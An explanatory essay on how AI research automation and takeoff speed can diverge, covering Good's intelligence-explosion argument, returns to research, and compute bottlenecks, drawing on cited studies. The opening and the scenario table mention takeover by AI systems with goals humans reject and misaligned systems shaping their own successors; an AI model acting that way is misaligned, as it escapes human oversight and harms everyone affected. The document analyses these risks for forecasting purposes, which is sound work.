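# How automated AI research and takeoff speed can come apart

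## What are research automation and takeoff speed, and why are they expected to go together?

Research automation is the share of the work of improving AI that AI systems do themselves, and full automation means they do all of it. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens in calendar time. Writers on the future of AI often treat automation as the cause of a fast takeoff. In their accounts, AI systems do the research, progress becomes very fast, and people run out of time to correct what goes wrong. The worst of these accounts end in takeover, where AI systems with goals humans would reject make the most important decisions about the future.

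Research automation is measured as a fraction of a body of work and takeoff speed as a length of time, so neither definition implies anything about the other. Anyone who expects heavy automation to bring a short takeoff therefore needs an argument for it. The best-known argument dates from 1965. Most of its steps are sound, but one needs premises that its author left out.

### What AI researchers do, and what they need computers for

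*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development (R&D) into four kinds of work. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to pursue. They then design experiments, which means writing and debugging code and gathering or generating data to train and evaluate models. Next, they run the experiments. This can be as simple as starting a program, but a large training run uses many machines, and someone has to watch for signs of failure and intervene, often by rule of thumb. Finally, they analyse the results, which lead to the next ideas.

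AI systems have entered these jobs unevenly, with programming furthest along. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability), in some cases more accurately than human experts. There is little data on whether AI can keep a large training run going when problems arise. AI's share of the work is also hard to measure, because the jobs change as AI takes them on. For example, people may spend more of their time checking that experiments were set up and run correctly.

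AI development uses computing power, or compute, in three ways that are easy to confuse. Training compute is used to train the model that a company eventually deploys, experimental compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run models after training, including any that do research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats the three separately in its models of AI progress, because a shortage of any one could hold back progress even when the others are plentiful. For example, a company with enough inference compute to run many AI researchers may still lack the experimental compute to test their ideas.

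### Measuring automation

The share of code that AI systems write is the easiest figure to collect. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own count, this share rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. But the figure doesn't measure whether a person or a machine had the idea behind the code. If writing code takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI cuts this to zero, the researcher works at most 1.7 times as fast, even though AI now writes all the code.

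A more demanding measure, and one closer to research automation as defined above, is the share of research work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's figure for this rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August, three months after the company put AI's share of its code above 80%.

Cunningham and colleagues define R&D automatability as AI's ability to make technological improvements on its own that at least match those of human researchers, at equal cost. They add that research could be automatable without being automated, because companies might keep employing people if new tools spread slowly or regulation requires it. Conversely, a company in a hurry might automate research that isn't yet automatable in this sense, using AI systems that are worse or more expensive than its staff because it can start them immediately and run many in parallel.

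No single number measures all of this. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose using several measures together, including how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and how much of its research budget goes to capital such as computers instead of to people. They also track the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress and the state of human oversight separately, without inferring one from another.

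### Measuring speed

Takeoff speed in the strict sense is the calendar time between two levels of capability, so measuring it requires defining those levels. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines three. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He allows decades for each step, though he thinks "within years" would not be an unreasonable guess. These definitions depend on comparing intelligence across systems on a single scale. For simplicity, Chalmers assumes this is possible, but he admits that the assumption is open to question.

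People also use "fast" to describe how quickly capability grows. One common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that the research group Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. According to Chan, Winter and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

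Finally, "fast" can mean that the growth rate is itself rising. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three patterns. As the technology improves, its proportional growth rate may fall, in which case progress fades; stay constant, which gives ordinary exponential growth; or rise, which gives acceleration. A time horizon that doubles every three months looks explosive on a chart with a linear scale, but its proportional growth rate is constant, so by this definition it is not accelerating.

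Acceleration can greatly shorten a takeoff. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider a case with full automation and no shortage of compute or data. They start from estimates that software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months, and assume, based on historical data, that each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, compared with over 40 at a constant rate. By the end, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

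Yet an accelerating process can also be slow. If superhuman AI is 100 units of capability away, steady progress of 50 units a year reaches it in two years. Progress that starts at one unit a year and doubles its pace every five years takes nearly twenty years, even though it accelerates the whole time. Evidence that AI progress is speeding up is therefore weaker evidence for a short takeoff than it may seem, unless we also know the starting pace and the distance to cover.

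### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a British statistician, set out the case for expecting an explosion in a few lines. As Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, has it, the reasoning runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is by definition one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
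3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first three steps leave almost no room for doubt. If a machine outperforms everyone at every intellectual task, it also outperforms everyone at designing machines, so research on such machines can be fully automated. Step 4 goes from the machine's ability to do this research to an explosion in progress. But an explosion depends on the rate of improvement, and Good gives no premise about rates. He does not say how much better each new machine would be than the last, how long it would take to design, or what it would cost to build and test. If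 each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as that predecessor had improved on the one before, machines would keep designing better machines forever, but the total gain would stay below a fixed limit.

Good had used the same "unquestionably" three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). There he imagined educating a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built, and asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. By "explosive", he meant far faster than had ever occurred before in any science, which is a claim about the rate of progress and doesn't imply that the rate keeps rising. The printed version already included an objection, in a bracketed note by an editor of the volume, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would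 need a very long time to make appreciable progress on them.

Chalmers restated the argument with the timing in its premises. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, each time "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create further intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of motivation or deliberate prevention. This version is more careful than Good's, but it depends on "soon after" as Good's depended on "unquestionably". Chalmers concedes in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the systems never had the capacity. A company with excellent automated researchers but too few chips for their experiments could be described either way.

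Chalmers also describes a "speed explosion", which has an explicit timescale. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of the designers' working time, and that the designers are AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. This conclusion follows because the argument assumes a rate of progress. Chalmers notes that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion are logically independent, so either could happen without the other.

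Another difficulty with Good's argument is that it starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human. By the usual definition, most of the takeoff is over by then. Current versions of the argument start earlier, with systems that do AI research about as well as people do. We cannot simply assume that such systems could easily make the next improvement.

### From automatable research to an explosion

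Cunningham and colleagues quote step 4 as an example of treating full automation as enough for acceleration, and their table of definitions separates the stages. Automatability concerns what AI can do and at what cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI systems can keep progress speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Research could be automatable without any acceleration if new ideas become harder to find faster than the AI systems doing the research improve, or if a scarce input constrains the feedback loop.

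The mathematical sense of "intelligence explosion" is too strict for most purposes, since physical limits rule out infinite capability. Chan, Winter and colleagues use the term more usefully, for a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They regard self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for an explosion driven by better software alone, but the twenty-year example shows that it is not sufficient.

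They expect automation to speed up AI progress, first because it would greatly enlarge the research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. Models produce about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, so that compute could supply a workforce of about 20 million, or between 2 and 200 million if the estimate is off by a factor of ten either way. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's. These automated workers would then build better and cheaper successors, which would enlarge the workforce again.

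They weigh four frictions against this: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. Good left out these premises about rates. Whether AI progress would keep accelerating under full automation depends on how strong the frictions are.

The converse expectation, that a very fast takeoff would have to come through automated research, rests on ruling out other causes, not on Good's argument. Chan, Winter and colleagues point out that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. If nothing else can drive progress that quickly, a fast takeoff implies automated research. A new method that human researchers find, or a large stock of computing power that suddenly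 comes into use, would be an exception.

Research automation can be high or low and takeoff can be fast or slow, which gives four combinations. There is no agreed threshold for either, so in the table "high" means that AI systems do most of the research, and "fast" means that takeoff lasts at most a year or two.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low research automation** | People do most of the research, and AI passes human ability over many years. | People do most of the research, and a new method or a jump in computing power carries AI far past human ability. |
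| **High research automation** | AI systems do most of the research, but a bottleneck such as experimental compute stretches takeoff over many years. | AI systems do most of the research, and each generation soon produces a better one. |

People who classify takeover scenarios care about the mixed cases, with automated research or a fast takeoff but not both, because society may have too little time to adapt even with enough human oversight of the research, or enough time but too little oversight. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe these two dangers separately. Classifying scenarios by speed alone would group a slow takeoff under human researchers with a slow takeoff under AI researchers, although only under AI researchers would misaligned systems have years to shape their own successors.

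## If AI did all AI research, would progress keep accelerating?

Full automation removes human researchers as a limit on AI progress, but progress could then be fast or slow, and it could speed up or slow down. Most recent work on the question uses a formula that economists use to describe innovation. Under that formula, two companies could fully automate their research on the same day and improve their software equally fast at first, yet one could then make in 17 months the progress that takes the other nine years.

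### More researchers, harder problems

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a simple example to explain how progress can slow down even when AI does all the research. A company has a fixed stock of computers, enough to run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the company knows how to run its AI on half the computing power, so the same computers can now run two researchers. Suppose the next halving is harder to find and takes six papers, which the two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Each halving takes longer than the last because the number of papers needed triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

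Now suppose that each halving takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and each later halving takes three quarters as long as the one before. Taken literally, the example ends with infinitely many researchers eight months after automation. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if the work needed for each halving grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles with each halving.

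The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research effort to date doubles. "Software" here means everything that improves AI apart from more or better hardware, such as algorithms, data and training methods. The first version of the example has an r of about 0.6, and the second has an r of about 1.7. If r is exactly 1, each doubling of software quality takes the same time.

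### The condition for acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues use the economists' formula for the same purpose:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software, and E is the effective research workforce. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of progress by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, so with a fixed workforce, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before.

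Under full automation, the workforce is itself made of software. If AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E is proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the formula and dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate of software:

(1/A) · dA/dt = k^λ · A^(λ−β)

As A rises, the growth rate rises if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. Since r = λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β).

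The 17-month calculation in the previous section uses this formula. Chan, Winter and colleagues set λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the last (2^(−0.39)). If λ were 0.71 with the same β, each doubling would take about 1.23 times as long as the last. The table compares the two cases, each with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

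| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.4) | λ = 0.71, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 0.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 10 months |
| Ninth doubling | about 16 days | 24 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | about 9 years |
| Pace at the end, compared with the start | more than 10 times as fast | about one seventh as fast |

AI systems do all the research in both columns, so an observer couldn't tell from that alone which column a company was in. Measurements of progress during the first doubling wouldn't help much either.

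Calculating the timing requires λ − β as well as r, because r determines only whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ − β determines how quickly the pace changes. With a λ of 1.40, doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, but economists usually keep λ at or below 1, on the grounds that researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), a simulation study of progress after full automation, uses 0.6. With r still at 1.4 and λ at 0.6, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the tenfold increase in pace takes about three years instead of 17 months. It also takes about 20 doublings of software quality instead of nine, so progress has more time to run into physical limits before then.

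### The initial jump

Both columns start from the recent pace of software progress, so they leave out any jump in pace when AI takes over the research. The pace would probably jump then, because the research workforce would suddenly be much larger. Eth and Davidson suggest, as a rough figure, that the doubling time could fall from six months to one or two.

Forethought defines full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In its model, this speeds up software progress only about 15 times. Having 30 times as many researchers in parallel contributes a factor of 2.8, because some work is duplicated and the other input, compute for experiments, stays fixed. Thinking 30 times as fast contributes a factor of 5.5. Five AI researchers surveyed about the same scenario gave estimates ranging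 from 2 to 20 times for the speed-up in overall AI progress. Forethought settles on a range of 2 to 32 times for software progress, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements before full automation.

The jump in pace happens once, and r then determines whether the pace rises or falls from its new level. People who argue about whether automated research would "speed up AI" often don't specify whether they mean the jump or the change in pace after it, and the answers can differ. Eth and Davidson work through a case with r = 0.7 in which the jump has shortened the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows throughout, yet software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. With r = 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on.

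A large enough jump can therefore produce a fast takeoff even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. An eightfold jump would shorten the nine-year case in the table to about 13 months. Full automation can be followed by a slow takeoff only if the jump is also modest, or if the distance to far superhuman AI is long enough for the fading to matter.

### Estimating r

Researchers can estimate r before full automation from human research. If software efficiency tripled over a period in which research effort also tripled, and both had been growing steadily, r would be about 1. The two growth rates are hard to measure. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field, and compared it with improvements in software. Their central estimates of r for three fields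 of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

Their 90% intervals are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third field. The last two extend below 1, so in those fields the data are compatible, or nearly compatible, with both columns of the table. Earlier estimates by Epoch AI, which Eth and Davidson collect, vary even more between fields: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles of a standard form.

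Counting authors can bias estimates of r in either direction. If a field is defined too narrowly, the count misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also drove progress. This doesn't matter if their numbers grew at the same rate as the number of authors inside the field, but nobody can be sure they did.

A more worrying bias comes from compute, which grew rapidly throughout the period the data cover. Some of the progress attributed to better software may have depended on bigger computers. Chan, Winter and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind current language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute but fairly small gains when it uses little. If automated researchers had to work with a fixed stock of computers, they would find fewer improvements of this kind, and the historical r would be too high for predicting their progress.

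Forethought's estimate gives an idea of how much this could matter. It starts from Epoch AI's figure for computer vision and adjusts it step by step.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also gives more capable AI, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI systems after the main training run | 4 |
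| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get new, larger scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought bases its correction for hardware scale on two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI measured the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance and found a doubling time of 16 months. Forethought multiplies r by nine sixteenths to account for the difference. The same correction would lower Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models from 1.89 to about 1.06, and their estimate for computer vision from 1.26 to about 0.7. A ratio from image recognition may not apply to language models, but a bias of this size would remove most of the evidence that r is above 1.

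The largest upward step, from 1.4 to 2.8, is no better supported. Forethought bases it on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Without this step, the final figure would be about 0.6. However, a separate Forethought estimate that counts only savings in the cost of running AI gives 1 to 2, though it leaves out the three downward corrections. Forethought's simulations use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which seems a fair reflection of how uncertain the figure is.

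### When better software doesn't mean more research

The condition r > 1 depends on the assumption that E is proportional to A, so that doubling the quality of software doubles the effective workforce. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with quantities that a company could measure. They use elasticities: the elasticity of one thing to another is the percentage by which the first changes when the second rises by 1%. In their model, progress accelerates without growth in outside inputs if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

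1. The return to research, which is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort, once the growing difficulty of new ideas has taken its share. In the notation above it equals λ/β.
2. The elasticity of research effort to AI capabilities, or how much more research gets done when AI systems become more capable.
3. The elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, or how much more capable AI systems become when algorithms improve.

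Chan, Winter and colleagues in effect set the product of the last two numbers to 1, so whether progress keeps accelerating depends only on r. But suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raised total research effort by only 0.6%, because research also requires things that better algorithms don't supply, such as compute for experiments. An r of 1.4 would then give a product of 0.84, and progress would slow even though AI did all the research. If instead a more capable AI researcher were worth many copies of a weaker one, the product could be above 1 even if r were somewhat below 1.

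The three numbers can also change as progress continues. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at improving some parts of model development than others, which could produce "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that use the same amount of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress on that process might accelerate for a while. But even if it eventually needed no compute, the total compute needed would only halve, and further progress would then depend on the other process.

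The acceleration might also be narrow. AI systems might keep getting better at optimising algorithms, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, without getting much better at work where success is harder to verify. The research loop would accelerate but most other abilities would not, so takeoff could be slow even with full automation and an r above 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to adding up researchers in a single number. If E is just a quantity of labour, then enough first-year computer science students could replace the best AI researcher in the world, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the research output per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Because the tasks depend on each other, too little progress on some of them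 holds back research as a whole.

Progress accelerates in this model only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough, because extra improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its share of the tasks with almost no compute, but progress is limited by how fast people do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more and more tasks, but the company has to spread a fixed stock of compute across them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't increase.

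Each condition has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli pools four estimates and finds that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient at fixed tasks, while research staff at the leading companies has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates (in logarithms) gives an r of 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizon and the spread of task lengths in METR's test suite to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. This gives an r of 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22).

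Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing where the uncertainty comes from. Efficiency was the weaker of the two conditions in 80% of draws, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. Progress accelerated in none of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress, but in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

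In Tadepalli's model, the share of work that needs people shrinks but never reaches zero. If we assume full automation instead, the capability condition drops out because there are no tasks left for people to slow down. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends only on the efficiency condition, which held in 56% of draws. So even if we grant that AI can do every research task, which is what most debates about automation are about, this evidence only slightly favors continued acceleration. The model also leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, which could only make acceleration harder.

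### How long each round takes

The economists' formula treats progress as continuous, with each improvement immediately helping to produce the next. In practice, developers have to find an improvement, build it into an AI system and put that system to work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time this takes the generation time and shows how much progress depends on it.

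For r above 1, the continuous formula predicts that capability becomes infinite on a definite date. Ord proves that when progress comes in rounds, this can happen only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. If each round takes half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, and even a constant gain per round is enough to make capability infinite. But if every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so capability on that date is finite however large the gain in each round.

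Few people expect infinite capability, so this result matters in practice because of what happens when the generation time stops falling. Ord thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can become arbitrarily short. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. AI systems can revise the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes a better AI researcher, and the gains from revising them would soon run out if nothing else changed.

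If the generation time reaches a minimum and each round still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential. Ord describes a plausible sequence in which progress starts at the pace of human research, accelerates as automation shortens the rounds, continues for a while at a much faster but constant rate, and then levels off. The acceleration would then be temporary, even under full automation.

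How fast the constant rate is in calendar time depends on both the length of each round and the gain it brings. If rounds take three months and each one doubles capability, capability grows 16-fold a year. If each round adds 10%, capability grows by 46% a year. Ord's result therefore rules out the most extreme trajectories, but it doesn't make a slow takeoff likely.

Training runs may take too long for the 17-month case to be possible. In that case, each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months, and a frontier training run now takes about three months. Some improvements, such as making an existing model cheaper to run, don't require a new training run, but many do.

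Forethought examines this problem in a variant of its simulation where developers retrain each new generation of AI from scratch. As software progress speeds up, training runs have to get shorter, or they become the bottleneck. Developers can shorten them by using some of their efficiency gains for faster training instead of more capable AI. Forethought assumes that every time the pace of progress doubles, training runs must become half as long, which uses up one doubling of software. If the pace would otherwise double after every five doublings of software, it now doubles after every six.

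Including retraining makes very little difference to the results. More than three years of progress happen in a single year in 57% of simulations with retraining and 56% without. This is partly because the adjustment works in both directions. When progress is slowing, developers can let training runs get longer, so progress slows less. But the variant assumes that developers can trade efficiency for shorter runs indefinitely. If training runs don't work below some minimum length, as Ord's argument suggests, retraining could limit how fast progress can get instead of only slowing it slightly.

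The formula may also fail when the workforce becomes enormous. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Philip Trammell's *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026) on this point. Economists have tested such formulas on industries that grow by a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, however many researchers are available.

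### The odds of a slow outcome

Forethought combines the initial jump, r and the distance to the limits of software in one simulation. The simulation assumes that compute stays constant after full automation and that nobody pauses the research for safety or legal reasons. Forethought estimates a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years. A year of progress means a year at the recent overall pace. Forethought attributes half of that pace to software and half to growing compute, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as it has recently to deliver three years of progress in one.

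Outcomes vary widely within the remaining 40%. Because compute no longer contributes, software progress has to double just to keep AI advancing at its old overall pace, and a doubling is the low end of Forethought's range for the initial jump. If the jump were that small and r were also at the bottom of its range, AI would make about half a year's worth of progress at the old pace in the first year after full automation, and about a fifth of a year's worth in the second. Few simulations come out this badly, but a milder version is more common. The jump leaves AI progress at less than twice its old pace in about a quarter of simulations, and r is below 1 in about 40%. If the two are independent, both happen in about one simulation in ten, and full automation then brings a modest speed-up that fades.

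The one-in-ten estimate is rough. Companies would probably keep buying computers, which would make progress faster than in the simulation, but governments or the companies themselves might pause, which would make it slower. Forethought also ran a variant where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation. The probability of more than ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%, but this variant also uses more optimistic values for r and for the distance to the limits. Forethought describes the whole exercise as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and puts little faith in the specific numbers.

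How far AI has to go matters as much as any of these. AI took three years to get from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent paragraphs, to the first version of ChatGPT. If a similar step would take AI from expert-level research ability to far beyond human ability, takeoff would probably happen within about a year of full automation, according to Forethought's figures. If that step would instead require ten years of progress at the recent pace, takeoff happens that quickly in only about one in five simulations.

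## Could a shortage of computing power for experiments keep automated research slow?

The estimates in the previous section mostly assume that a fixed stock of computers slows research, but that enough extra labour can make up for it. Some critics think the fixed stock could be a hard limit. AI research depends on experiments, which need compute. A company that automates its research gains an enormous workforce but no new chips, so its automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting for results. Progress might then be only a few times as fast as with human researchers, and it would slow as ideas got harder to find. This is the main way full automation could coincide with a slow takeoff.

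### Where research compute goes

Researchers can't yet predict from theory how well a new training method will perform, so they train models with it and measure the results. They test promising ideas at several scales before using them in the final training run, which produces the released model, because a mistake in that run is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for three to five and a half months.

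Even so, final training runs account for a small part of the research budget. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 compute spending from press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the $1 billion being one year's portion of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending at $2 billion. Outsiders don't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of R&D compute. It estimated that the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $500 million.

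The investor documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the rest of that year, so the figures are approximate. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports much the same pattern at two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
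| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share is about 12%. Each company used the rest of its R&D compute for experiments, synthetic training data, and models it never released.

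These are shares of spending, and experiments' share of the actual computation is probably smaller. Chips sit idle while researchers debug code, restart failed jobs or decide what to run next. Automated researchers working around the clock could recover some of that time without new chips, but the gain would be limited. Denain and Wu assume that even training runs achieve only 15% to 35% of a chip's theoretical peak, so perfect use of the hardware would make them three to seven times faster, and a company could make that improvement only once.

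Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff also expect experiments to need a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which automated research leads to superhuman AI within a few years, projects that the leading company will use 35% of its compute for experiments and only 5–10% to run the AI systems that do the research. With that split, moving chips from those AI systems to experiments would not help much. Even if the company used all its compute for experiments, they would have less than three times as much as before.

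None of this proves that compute would hold back automated research. Companies may run so many experiments because compute is cheap compared with their researchers' time. If that time were almost free, companies might plan each experiment more carefully and need fewer of them. Whether compute would slow research down depends on how well labour can replace it.

### A ceiling on research speed

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, a company with plenty of researchers can get by with little compute, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits output.

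Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses the critics' argument in a standard formula, the constant-elasticity production function, before arguing against it:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments, and L is research labour, each scaled to equal 1 at today's level. The weight α reflects how much research depends on compute. The exponent ρ equals 1 − 1/σ, so it is negative when σ is below 1.

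Suppose that K stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, because it is 1 divided by a positive power of L. Only the compute term remains, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), this is

maximum Y = 2^(σ/(1−σ))

The table shows the ceiling for several values of σ. It also shows the pace with 900 times as much labour, which is Forethought's figure for full automation in the previous section.

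| σ | ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.7 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 0 | 30 times | no ceiling |

Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which puts the maximum speedup in software progress between 2 and 100 times. The critics Forethought responds to used 0.7, an estimate for American manufacturing. At that value, an unlimited supply of researchers, however brilliant, would make software progress only five or six times faster.

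The ceiling applies to the pace at the start, and progress would slow from there because ideas keep getting harder to find and extra labour can no longer compensate. In the previous section's 17-month example, software initially doubled in 4.5 months and each doubling needed about twice as much research effort as the last. If we keep those figures but assume the company hits a ceiling of 4 on the first day, the first doubling takes five weeks, the fifth takes a year and a half, and all nine take about 50 years. With a ceiling of 32, all nine take about six years.

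These figures assume that the company's compute stays fixed, but companies are buying more of it quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. The ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so if experimental compute tripled every year, the 50 years would shrink to under four. The speed of takeoff would then depend mainly on how fast the world could make chips, even though AI did all the research.

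If σ is exactly 1, research effort has no ceiling, but a shortage of compute can still slow progress. With compute fixed and equal weights on labour and compute, a 1% increase in labour raises research effort by only 0.5%. Progress would then keep accelerating only if r, the returns to research effort, were above 2, but the central estimates for AI research in the previous section were between 1.2 and 1.9.

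The ceiling also depends heavily on the equal weights. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which at today's levels is its weight in the formula. If compute made up two thirds of research spending, the ceiling at σ = 0.83 would fall from 32 to about 8.

### Reasons to doubt the ceiling

Forethought gives several reasons not to apply the estimates from manufacturing to AI research. One is that the data behind them usually come from industries where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research would change it by a factor of hundreds or more. Under the formula, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if σ is 1, a difference that could easily disappear in noisy data. With 900 times the labour, output doubles if σ is 0.5 and rises 30-fold if σ is 1.

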